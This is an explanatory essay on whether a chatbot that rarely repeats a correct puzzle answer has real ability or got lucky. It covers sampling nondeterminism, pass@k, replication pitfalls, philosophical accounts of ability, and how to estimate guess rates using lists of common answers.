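# Telling lucky guesses from real ability when a chatbot rarely repeats its correct answer

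## Why the same chatbot gives different answers to the same puzzle

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that generates text one small piece at a time. It chooses each piece partly at random, so two people who type the same question can get different replies. This matters more for a puzzle with one correct answer than for an essay or a recipe, because the same model can be right in one conversation and wrong in the next, which makes it hard to tell whether the model can solve the puzzle.

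Suppose a user gives a chatbot a puzzle with a short answer, gets the correct answer, and posts a screenshot, claiming that the model has solved the puzzle. Other people run the same puzzle 40 more times and get the correct answer 3 times. Some readers take the screenshot as proof that the model can solve the puzzle, while others take the 37 failures as proof that it got lucky.

An *attempt* is one run of a model on a problem, in a new session, ending in one answer. The *success rate*, written p, is the probability that an attempt gives the correct answer. Three successes in 40 attempts give an estimate of about 7.5% for p, but with so few successes the true value could be well above or below that. The count excludes the run the user posted, because the user would probably not have posted a failure.

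### How a model draws an answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the prompt and everything written so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and starts over for the next. This procedure is called sampling. The formula has one adjustable setting, the temperature T. In the form that Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025) give in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, a token i with score yᵢ gets the probability

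P(i) = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with scores 2 and 1. At T = 1 the first has a probability of 73% and the second 27%. Halving the temperature sharpens the split to 88% and 12%; doubling it flattens the split to 62% and 38%. As T approaches zero the probability of the top token approaches 100%. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

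Many current models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the final answer and can run to thousands of tokens. A token drawn early can determine which idea the rest of the reasoning pursues. The probability of one complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and p is the sum of those products over every response that ends in the correct answer. Each wrong answer has a probability calculated the same way, so a given model with given settings has a distribution of final answers to the puzzle. If one attempt in ten opens with the right idea, three quarters of those carry it through to the correct answer, and no other attempt succeeds, then p = 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5%. The remaining 92.5% could be spread over dozens of wrong answers or fall almost entirely on one tempting mistake.

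### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

A model often gives different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where its output ought to be fixed. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text reaches Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

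The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so a user's reply depends very slightly on how busy the server is. Usually this changes only the last digits of the scores, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and the texts diverge from there. When the researchers used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical, though they took longer to generate.

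In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much correctness varies when the same model runs on different set-ups. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation across the 12 set-ups of about 9 percentage points when the software computed in a common 16-bit number format, and of zero in a 32-bit format. In one divergence they traced, the two leading tokens in the first run were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%; in the second run, "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point. They attributed the varying order of additions to the way the chip schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines disagreed, because the same matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on a chip gives the same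 result to the last bit, and named the changing batch size as the main reason. The dispute hardly matters to someone trying to repeat a chatbot's answer, since users of a hosted service control neither thread scheduling nor batch size.

Users cannot set the temperature to zero on many of the strongest models. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and its GPT-6 Astra model does not allow reasoning to be turned off. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic also tells developers to leave the setting out. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 accepts the setting but ignores it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models sitting a graduate exam, sent R1 the same prompt twice with the temperature at zero and got the same correct answer through two derivations that differed token by token.

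Even if temperature zero worked as intended, it would not reveal the model's "real" answer, because greedy decoding follows a single path through the tokens and ignores all the others. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared temperatures across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them, and the gaps between temperatures were mostly around two percentage points or less. The effect on a single puzzle could be much larger. A model with p = 7.5% under ordinary sampling might be wrong every time under greedy decoding or, with luck, right every time, and neither result would reveal the 7.5% rate.

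### What repeated attempts add up to

A low success rate per attempt can still produce a correct answer fairly soon. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent, as fresh sessions with nothing carried over should be, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a chatbot solves a puzzle on 7.5% of attempts, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.925¹⁰, or about 46%. A user who tries ten times therefore has about a 54% chance of getting at least one correct answer, which they might post as a screenshot. With 40 attempts, the chance rises to about 96%.

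The formula applies to one puzzle at a time. Atil and colleagues gave the hosted model GPT-4o the same 100 multiple-choice college mathematics questions in ten identical runs at temperature zero. The median run got 69% of the questions right. The model answered 88% correctly in at least one run but only 44% in all ten, so it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on another 44%. The questions differ in difficulty, which an average hides. If every question had the same 69% success rate and the runs were independent, the model would have answered practically all of them correctly at least once, but it never answered 12% correctly. Each question also had only four options, so random guessing would get 94% of them right at least once in ten runs, compared with GPT-4o's 88%.

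Counting successes also requires a *verifier*, meaning any procedure that accepts or rejects an answer, such as a unit test for computer code, a proof checker or another model. For the invented puzzle, the verifier compares the chatbot's answer with the known one, but a person or program first has to find that answer in the chatbot's reply. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) used three automatic rules to extract final answers from the same 1,319 replies to school mathematics problems. Measured accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%, depending on the rule. With only 40 attempts, a person can and should read every reply.

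### Solving, guessing and recall

A model can give a correct answer in three ways. It may solve the puzzle by working from the information given. It may guess, for instance by picking one of a few plausible candidates or by making two mistakes that cancel out. The *guess rate*, g, is the probability that an attempt gives the correct answer without solving the problem, and measuring it takes separate experiments. Finally, the model may rely on *recall*, giving the correct answer because the answer, or a close copy, was in its training data or because it found the answer online.

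A short correct answer looks the same whether the model solved the puzzle, guessed or recalled the answer. A success rate of 7.5% is little more informative by itself. Solving produces that rate in the example described earlier, where one attempt in ten hits on the right idea and most of those carry it through. But a model that narrows the field to 13 candidates in every attempt and then picks one at random would succeed 7.7% of the time, and 40 attempts would be too few to distinguish the two. Recall can also be inconsistent, since a half-remembered answer may appear in some attempts and lose out to a more natural-looking mistake in the rest.

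OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026 for that model, so a puzzle that someone made up in June 2026 is unlikely to have been in its training data unless it is a reworded version of an old one, as many puzzles are. If web search is on, the model may find the puzzle and its answer online, even if they were published after the cutoff.

### What can differ between the posted run and a replication

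People who repeat a posted puzzle usually know only the chatbot's name and the text in the screenshot, but the name can cover several models. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide alone lists four, called Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. The same version of a model may also behave a little differently through another supplier. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a set of 100 simple questions about compass directions 90 times through Microsoft's interface and 90 times through OpenAI's. The mean scores were 0.833 and 0.840 respectively, a tiny but statistically significant difference.

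The reasoning setting probably matters more for a hard puzzle. GPT-6 Astra has five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and a higher level generally means more reasoning before the answer. Defaults differ between models, so two people who never change the setting may run the puzzle with quite different amounts of reasoning. Anthropic sets Claude Fable 5.2 to high effort by default and its cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, and warns developers that a request that omits the setting will run one level higher on Fable, with different results. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, that model defaults to no reasoning effort.

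Anyone who repeats a puzzle through a developer's interface also has to choose how long a reply may be. Verma ran the small model Qwen3-8B on the school mathematics problems with a limit of eight tokens and then with 1,024. Accuracy rose from 0.08% to 93.18%, because the short limit cut off practically every reply before it reached an answer. A milder version of this mistake is easy to make. With reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, the same model used up the whole limit on reasoning and scored 8.4%, which could be mistaken for the score of a model that rarely gets the answer. For models that people download and run themselves, the number format can also change the output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and Zhou (2026) switched only from one 16-bit format to another, and between 49% and 100% of prompts gave a different output.

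The exact prompt also matters. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs when a prompt was repeated exactly, and in 57% when it was slightly altered. Those figures include differences in wording as well as in the answer, so they overstate the risk for a puzzle with a short answer. Someone who retypes a puzzle from a screenshot can still leave out a condition or lose the layout of a diagram, and the screenshot may not show earlier messages in the conversation or the user's standing instructions to the chatbot.

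Tools and memory can change how a chatbot reaches a correct answer. A chatbot that can run code may try every possible answer to a puzzle that it could not reason through in words. One with web search may find the solution. Once the screenshot has spread, the chatbot may find that too, so a later replication may succeed by looking up the answer, although the original run did not. Some chatbots also store notes from earlier conversations. If the user had spent an hour on the puzzle the day before, the posted run may have started with hints, in which case it was not a fresh attempt in the sense defined above.

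For these reasons, the posted run and the 40 attempts may be draws from two different distributions. A model with high reasoning effort and a code tool might get the puzzle right most of the time, while the same model on default settings gets it right 7.5% of the time. Both the screenshot and the failed replications would then be accurate reports. Blackwell and colleagues recommend recording the model, version, interface, settings, number of repeats and date of every test, but few people who post a screenshot do this. In the invented case, we assume that the 40 attempts all used one model, one prompt and one group of settings, and that nobody knows for certain what the poster used, so the 7.5% is an estimate of p for the replicators' set-up only.

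## What it means for a model to be able to solve a problem

Readers can agree that the posted answer and 3 of the 40 later attempts were correct, and still disagree about whether the model can solve the puzzle. They may mean different things by "can". One may mean that the model has solved the puzzle at least once, another that it usually does, and a third that it would if someone asked in the right way. Researchers and philosophers have defended versions of all three meanings.

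Four invented models help to tell the definitions apart:

- The *rare solver* is right in 3 of 40 attempts, each time by sound reasoning from the information given. In the other 37 its reasoning goes wrong.
- The *guesser* is also right in 3 of 40, by picking at random from 13 plausible candidates each time.
- The *reciter* is right in all 40 by recall. It would fail on a new puzzle of the same kind.
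- The *prompt-dependent model* fails all 40 attempts with the posted wording. After someone rewords the puzzle, it succeeds in 36 of 40 by sound reasoning.

### One success is enough

On the most generous definition, a model can solve a puzzle if it has solved it once. This fits how we ordinarily think about people, since someone who did a thing was evidently able to do it. The philosopher Mandelkern points out that this conflicts with the equally natural idea that being able to do something means having it under control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates the conflict with Anthony Kenny's hopeless darts player, who hits the bull once in a lifetime and cannot repeat it. It also describes how Alfred Mele keeps both ideas by distinguishing simple ability from intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. Someone who rolls a six with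 a fair die had only the simple ability to roll it. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Ability, control, and chance*, likewise argues that ability has a weaker and a stronger sense. People who argue about a screenshot of a correct answer are presumably interested in the stronger sense, since nobody doubts that the model produced the answer.

The best-known argument for taking single successes seriously came from the writer Gwern Branwen in 2020, when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was new. Branwen argued that sampling a model's answers can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A model that answers a hard question correctly must have had what it needed to do so, but a model that fails may have had it too, and failed because of a badly written prompt, too little room for context, the way words are split into tokens, or an unlucky draw. Branwen compared this with an IQ test, which is hard to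 ace by accident but trivially easy to fail on purpose. On this view, one working prompt is enough to show that a model has an ability. Branwen's evidence included questions that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had collected as failures by putting them to AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a modified GPT-3. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the same questions to GPT-3 directly, it answered half of them correctly.

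The claim about absence seems right. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) makes a similar point about test items: a model may fail one because of unstable generation, ambiguous wording or an error in reading its answer, so a single failure does not show why the model failed. As with the prompt-dependent model, even 40 failures may reveal little if every attempt used the same wording. The drawback is that no number of failures can refute a claim of this kind, because there is always another prompt to try.

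A correct answer doesn't always show that an ability is present. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and draws every token at random, with equal probability, from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could write any text that a language model can. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the answer to a puzzle is a single token, UNIFORM will produce it about once in 50,000 tries. Branwen's comparison to an IQ test works because the test has many questions, and nobody gets them all right by accident. A puzzle with a short answer is more like one of those questions, which someone could get right by luck.

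So a single success can count only if the model reached the answer by sound means. The definition then includes a model that rarely solves the problem and one that solves it only with certain prompts, but excludes one that guesses. It also excludes a model that recites a memorized answer. Branwen's word was "knowledge", and such a model does know the answer, but it can't work the answer out.

This definition also treats a model that solves a puzzle once in a million attempts the same as one that solves it every time. The measure pass@k limits the number of attempts to k, but someone still has to choose k.

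### Success at a stated rate

Another way to exclude flukes is to require that the model succeed often. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts problems by the probability that a model answers them correctly. If the probability is below a tiny bound, ε, the model effectively cannot solve the problem. If it is above a second bound, δ, the model has a stable capability, which the paper contrasts with "lucky guesses". A puzzle with a success rate of 7.5% would fall between the two bounds for most choices of δ.

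A high success rate does not rule out luck. Tossing a coin gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question half the time, which satisfies any δ up to 50%. The reciter satisfies every δ. At a threshold of 50%, the rare solver and the guesser both fail, so the definition does not distinguish them.

The most prominent threshold in AI evaluation is probably the 50% success rate used by METR, an organisation that tests what advanced models can do. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve relating the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

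The same results could mean that a model can do four-hour tasks or only five-minute tasks, depending on the success rate that "can" requires. On a logistic curve, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. Suppose the factor is two and the 50% horizon is four hours. The odds are then 1 to 1 at four hours, 2 to 1 at two hours and 4 to 1 at one hour. Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%, so the 80% horizon is one hour. A 98% success rate requires odds of 49 to 1, which puts the horizon at about five minutes.

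METR chose a 50% success rate for its time horizons largely because it is the easiest level to estimate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no horizon at 99%, and eight runs per task would be too few to estimate one well, because a model with a true success rate of 95% would pass all eight about 66% of the time, and a model with a rate of 99% would do so about 92% of the time. METR (2026) also warns that a 50% horizon does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks, since some are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

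Other thresholds are just as defensible. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaced the fixed percentage with the success rate of the human experts in METR's data, and measured the task length up to which a model is more reliable than those experts. On that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% measure over the same period. The choice of curve also affects the estimates. METR (2026) explained that the logistic curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% one.

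Any threshold for saying that a model "can" solve a problem is a convention. Nothing special happens inside a model when its success rate rises from 49% to 51%, and where to set the threshold depends on how much harm a failure would do and how easily someone could catch it. Thresholds can still be useful, but such a claim is incomplete unless it includes the threshold used.

A claim that a model can solve a problem should also name the situations it covers. METR's curve runs across many tasks, so a 50% chance at four hours might mean that the model succeeds half the time on every four-hour task, or always on half of them and never on the rest. Philosophers who define ability by frequency also have to choose which situations count. Jaster defends one such definition, the success view, in *Agents' Abilities*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, a person has an ability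 if they succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. For the prompt-dependent model, the proportion is 0% if the relevant situations are fresh attempts with the posted wording, and 90% if they are attempts with the new one. If there are ten natural ways to word the puzzle, and the model succeeds 90% of the time with two of them and never with the others, the proportion across all ten is 18%.

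Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, accepts that abilities can be more or less liable to fail, but argues that this liability is not the same as the proportion of tries that fail. If so, the model's 37 failures in 40 tries measure its performance in one set of situations, but do not settle how liable its ability is to fail.

### Success when the model tries

The prompt-dependent model seems to fail partly because of how the question is asked. Philosophers have long handled such cases with a conditional: a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a well-known problem for the simple version. A good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, so it is false that she would have made it if she had tried. But she was surely able to make putts like that one. One reply is that she had the general ability and lacked only the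 specific ability to make that putt at that moment.

Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional to AI models and add a requirement of reliability. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at the task across a range of queries whenever aiming at the task best explains that output. The background conditions include the prompt and the sampling settings. On this view, a better prompt gives the model a better chance to show its ability, much as good lighting helps an antiques expert spot a forgery without making them more expert.

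In this account, whether a model is trying depends on which explanation best predicts what it would do if the input were different. Trying does not require a will or a conscious mind. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test in which the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that does not.

In a toy example, a model that answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34 may be adding. To check, a tester can change 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and then replace the plus sign with the word "plus", which should leave the answer the same. If the prompt first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer is still correct, but it will not change when 23 becomes 24. If the prompt instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may happen to give 57, but its answer is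 likely to change when only the wording changes. The correct answer is not evidence that the model can add in either of these two cases.

The reciter fails this test much as the model that always outputs 57 does. If someone changes a clue so that the puzzle has a new solution, the reciter will probably still give the old one. Harding and Sharadin compare such a model to a man who has memorised which vases in a collection are Ming and which are forgeries. He would be useful to an auctioneer who sold only those vases, but he cannot detect forgeries in general. The guesser fails because its answers vary at random. The prompt-dependent model passes because it reliably succeeds with the new wording.

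A model that solves a problem only rarely is harder to classify. Its answer often changes between attempts even when the prompt stays the same, so the test as written would reject most of its outputs, including genuine attempts that went wrong. A tester could instead compare the distribution of answers over many attempts, but the result would still depend on what counts as trying. In the earlier worked example, only one attempt in ten opens with the right idea. The model succeeds on 7.5% of tries if trying means working on the puzzle at all, and on 75% if it means pursuing the right idea. The second figure is much more impressive, although both describe the same behaviour.

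A related objection to the conditional is that the subject may be unable to try. Keith Lehrer imagined someone so averse to red sweets that he could not choose one, although he would take one if he chose to. Harding and Sharadin concede that a similar problem would arise for a model whose training had removed every tendency to attempt some harmful task. They mention a possible repair, which is to check whether some action that leads to success is practically available, and they suggest measuring availability by how likely the model is to perform that action. For the rare solver, this measure would again depend on the one-in-ten chance of starting with the right idea.

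Harding and Sharadin count the random seed, the number from which the software generates its draws, among the background conditions. Someone testing a single puzzle could therefore pick a seed with which the guesser happens to get it right, and with that seed fixed, the guesser might get it right every time. Their account prevents this by requiring success across a range of queries, since a lucky seed for one puzzle is unlikely to work for the next. But this changes the claim from "it can solve this puzzle" to "it can solve puzzles like this". They acknowledge that for a very specific capability, almost any change to the input may be relevant, which leaves the test with little to hold constant.

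The word "reliably" in the conditional also implies a threshold, which Harding and Sharadin say varies with the capability. For a harmful behaviour such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which it occurs may be enough to cause concern.

### Getting it right because of competence

Each definition has had to exclude successes that come from the wrong source. In *Knowing full well* (2008), the philosopher Ernest Sosa identifies the right source as skill, using three ways in which an archer's shot can be good. It is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of the skill. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, but a gust of wind blows the arrow off course and a second gust blows it back so that it hits the bullseye. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hit the target as a result of the second gust rather than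 the archer's skill.

The same can happen in a chain of thought when two mistakes cancel out. The answer is correct and much of the reasoning may be good, but the reasoning is not why the answer is correct. Sosa's scheme does not require the performer to be an agent. He applies it to bridges and thermostats, and gives a bridge credit for withstanding a storm if it does so because of its construction.

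In an interview with Richard Marshall, Sosa traces the idea to Aristotle, who observed that someone can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or under another person's supervision without being proficient in grammar. A model that guesses correctly is like the person who succeeds by chance. A model that recalls a solution is closer to the supervised person, because whoever wrote the solution in the training data worked it out. Such a model does have a dependable competence, but in remembering rather than in solving the problem.

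This makes it possible to set out the inference from "it was right" to "it can do it" with its usually unstated premises:

1. The model gave the correct answer in this attempt.
2. The answer was correct because of some competence of the model, and not by luck.
3. That competence was the ability to work out the answer from the information in the puzzle.
4. A model that has succeeded in this way once can solve the puzzle.

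Therefore, the model can solve the puzzle.

Premise 2 fails when a correct answer is lucky. The guesser satisfies premise 1 three times in 40, but its choice among its 13 candidates doesn't depend on the puzzle. Kenny gives a closely matching example of a person who can pick a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack, but can't pick a red one on request. Similarly, the guesser can pick one of 13 candidates, one of which is correct, but can't pick the correct one on request.

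When a model recalls the answer, premise 2 still holds but premise 3 is false. Repeated success is therefore good evidence against luck but little evidence against recall. For a puzzle with many possible answers, 40 correct answers in 40 attempts make luck very unlikely, but a model reciting the answer would get the same result.

The definitions disagree about premise 4. The model that rarely solves the puzzle satisfies the first three premises each time it is right, so whether it "can" solve the puzzle depends on whether one success is enough or it must succeed at some minimum rate. More evidence about its three successes would not settle this, because the disagreement is about what "can" means.

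Sosa separates these matters with the example of Diana, a hunter who takes a long shot in poor light and a strong wind. She is extremely unlikely to hit, and taking the shot may be a bad decision, but if the arrow hits because of her skill, the shot is still apt. Likewise, whether an attempt was a solution depends on how it reached its answer, however rare solutions are. The success rate p doesn't quite measure how often the model solves the puzzle, because it also counts correct guesses and recalled answers. If recall plays no part, the probability that an attempt solves the puzzle is p − g, where g is the guess rate. That is about 7.5% for the rare solver and zero for the guesser, although both were right 3 times in 40.

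## How often a right answer appears without any solving

To know how much of a 7.5% success rate comes from solving, we need to estimate the guess rate, g. It rarely equals one divided by the number of possible answers, because people who set puzzles like tidy answers, and a model trained on what people write has probably learned to expect them.

### When every answer is equally likely

Dividing by the number of answers works if the guesser picks evenly among n possible answers and picks afresh each time. Then g = 1/n, and the chance that at least one of k guesses is correct is

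1 − (1 − 1/n)^k

which is the formula for pass@k with 1/n in place of p. With four options and ten guesses it gives the 94% mentioned earlier. With whole numbers from 0 to 999, the answer format of the American mathematics competition AIME, a single guess has a 0.1% chance and 1,024 guesses have a 64% chance. The figure falls short of 100% because fresh guesses often repeat a number. Someone who worked through the numbers in order would be certain to hit the answer within 1,000 guesses.

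The number of correct answers expected from guessing depends on how many answers the model is choosing among, which may be far fewer than the puzzle's format allows. Forty guesses from 0 to 999, with each number equally likely, would produce 0.04 correct answers on average, so getting three by luck would be very unlikely. If the model were instead guessing evenly among 13 candidates that included the correct answer, about three correct guesses would be expected.

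Repeated success doesn't rule out guessing. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a model guessing at random among five options would get one question right ten times out of ten about once in ten million, but this assumes that each guess is independent. A model that always picks option C when it can't solve a question will be right all ten times whenever the answer is C.

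Some ways of guessing also score much higher than others. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a benchmark of computer security skills, includes malware questions with nine options, any number of which may be correct, and an answer counts only if it selects exactly the right set. Nine options allow 511 different selections, so a guesser who picks one of these at random would score 0.2%. A guesser who first picks at random how many options to tick, and then which ones, would score 0.63%. One who always ticks a single option would score 4.3%, because 236 of the 608 questions have only one correct option. That is 22 times the score from picking among all 511 selections at random, and it requires only a hunch about how people write questions, with no knowledge of malware.

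### Why puzzle answers are easier to guess than they look

Mathematics problems show something similar, even when they offer no options. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, sorted 7,399 problems from MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems, by the form of their correct answers. For 56% of the problems, the answer has a form with few enough members to guess from:

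| Form of the correct answer | Share of problems | Chance that one random guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number from −10 to 10 | 24.41% | 4.76% |
| Other whole number from −100 to 100 | 22.99% | 0.50% |
| Simple fraction | 7.51% | 1.00% |
| Item from a short fixed list | 0.62% | 20.00% |
| Percentage | 0.42% | 0.99% |

The last column is calculated, not measured by testing a model. For instance, there are 21 whole numbers from −10 to 10, so the chance of guessing the right one is 1/21, or 4.76%. The column assumes that the guesser knows which form of answer to expect, but the wording of a problem often shows this. A question that begins "how many" seldom has a fraction as its answer. If the other 44% of problems are counted as impossible to guess, the average chance across all the problems is about 1.5% per guess.

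Within each form, some answers are much more common than others. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) suspected that a small set of common answers would be correct for many of the questions in standard tests. They list the hundred most frequent answers in MATH's training problems, and the top ten are, in order, 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 0, 12 and 10. Lower on the list, 60 comes before 13, 100 before 19 and 120 before 21, apparently because people who write mathematics problems prefer numbers with many divisors.

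A made-up case shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the answers to some kind of puzzle run from 0 to 999, that ten favourites account for 5% of answers each, and that the other half of the answers are spread evenly over the remaining 990 numbers. A guesser who draws from the same distribution will be right, averaged over many puzzles, with probability

10 × 0.05² + 990 × (0.5/990)² ≈ 2.5%

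which is 25 times the even rate of 0.1%. For a single puzzle, however, this average is beside the point. If the answer is one of the favourites, g is 5%. If it is an awkward number such as 847, g is about 0.05%, or half the even rate. So g depends on the particular model and the particular answer. Three correct answers in 40 are much less impressive when the answer is 12 than when it is 847, although both puzzles may have the same format.

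Training may also make models better at guessing. Many current models go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. A lucky guess passes this check as easily as a real solution. Wang and colleagues point out that GRPO, a common form of this training, gives rare successes extra weight. If a model gets 1 of 16 attempts right, that attempt counts about 3.9 (√15) times as much as a correct attempt in a group where half are right. On a four-option question, blind guessing would get 4 of the 16 right on average, so a single success is no sign of reasoning.

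They removed the extra weight and trained a small model with half a billion parameters. It averaged 43.1% on four tests with few possible answers, compared with 38.5% after ordinary GRPO, while both versions averaged about 30% on four tests with open answers. These results fit the idea that GRPO had been teaching the model to guess. But the evidence is weak, because DAPO, an existing variant that keeps the extra weight, reached 42.8% on the tests with few possible answers.

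### A list of common answers against a thousand attempts

Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a tiny language model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt, but got 57% right at least once when given 10,000 attempts per problem. This might mean that even very small models have hidden abilities that enough attempts will bring out. Yona and colleagues asked how much of the gain a guesser who never reads the problem would also get.

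They used the same 128 MATH test problems, sampled 1,000 answers per problem from each model, and measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. As a baseline, they submitted the same list for every test problem, made up of the k most common answers in MATH's training problems. A mixed strategy took ten answers from the model and the other k − 10 from the top of the list.

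For Llama-3-70B at k = 1,000, the model's own answers covered 97% of the competition problems, the mixed strategy covered 91%, and the list alone covered 73%. The list is a fixed set of training answers, guessed without looking at the question. Counting 1, 2, 3 and so on did about as well as the list up to roughly 100 guesses. Beyond that, the list did better because it also contains common fractions and negative numbers.

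To show what a model adds to such a list, Yona and colleagues rescale the coverage:

normalised coverage = (coverage of the model − coverage of the list) / (1 − coverage of the list)

A model that does no better than the list scores zero, and one that covers every problem scores 100%. Llama-3-70B scores (0.97 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) = 0.24/0.27, or about 89%. The list misses about 35 of the 128 problems, and the model misses about 4. The mixed strategy scores 0.18/0.27, or about 67%. Ten attempts with the model plus guesses therefore give three quarters of the improvement that a thousand attempts give.

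Yona and colleagues suggest that models either know the answer or can do little better than guess, which may be too strong. The difference between 97% and 91% is about eight problems, and coverage figures alone can't show whether the model occasionally solved those or guessed answers that aren't on the list.

All eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, had negative normalised coverage, meaning they did worse than they would have by ignoring the problems and reciting the list. When the researchers read ten correct answers from Pythia-12B, the best of the eight, the reasoning was wrong in nine. In one problem, two cyclists, Josh and Mike, set out towards each other from houses 13 miles apart, and the question is how far Mike had ridden when they met. Pythia-12B gave the correct answer, 5 miles, after arriving at the equation 10 = 4x and wrongly concluding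 that x = 5.

A score below the baseline doesn't prove that every success was a guess. The list has an advantage unrelated to reasoning, because it never repeats an answer, while a model's thousand attempts usually contain far fewer than a thousand different ones. Reading the replies is a more direct way to check for guessing, and the result can be very different for another model. Yona and colleagues note that Brown's team checked 105 correct answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to school mathematics problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them.

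The list did even better on questions of fact. Yona and colleagues took 128 questions from the EntityQuestions collection and made a separate list of common answers for each type of question. With enough guesses, the lists overtook every model they tried, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The result depended heavily on the type of question. The list beat the models on questions about the position a sports player plays, which have only 52 different answers in the training set, but lost on questions about the name of someone's child, which have 9,608.

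These models are all old now, with Pythia dating from 2023 and Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 from 2024. Current models solve most MATH problems at the first attempt, so guessing could explain much less of their success. Newer models don't change the 73% figure, which describes the problems and their answers and was produced without using any model.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tests newer models on a different task, answering 2,250 questions that people wrote about 800 PDF documents. The researchers asked six leading models to answer without the documents. Accuracy ranged from 9.1% (Claude Haiku) to 15.2% (GPT-5) and averaged 11.2%. The researchers attribute about 3 percentage points of that average to chance on yes/no and other two-way questions, and the remaining 8 to facts that the models remembered from training.

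The split between chance and memory is based on question type, so a good guess at a year or a round sum of money would count as memory. Whether by chance or memory, models that could not see the evidence were right more often, on average, than the model in the invented case, which had the whole puzzle. That average mixes questions that are easy to guess with many that are practically impossible, so it can't be used as the guess rate for one particular puzzle.

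### Estimating the guess rate for one puzzle

To estimate g for a single puzzle, a tester takes the model and settings that produced the 3 successes in 40, removes whatever lets the model solve the puzzle, and counts how often the correct answer still appears. It is hard to remove enough to prevent solving without changing how the model guesses.

The most drastic option is to withhold the question. For multiple-choice tests, *BenchMarker* (2026) provides a prompt that gives the model only the options, with instructions to find the correct answer by any strategy and to guess the missing question. A model then compares the guessed question with the real one. This check is sensible because a model that can work out the question from the options can go on to solve it. For a puzzle without options, the tester can state only the form of the answer, such as a whole number below 1,000 or a six-letter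 English word, and ask for the most likely answer.

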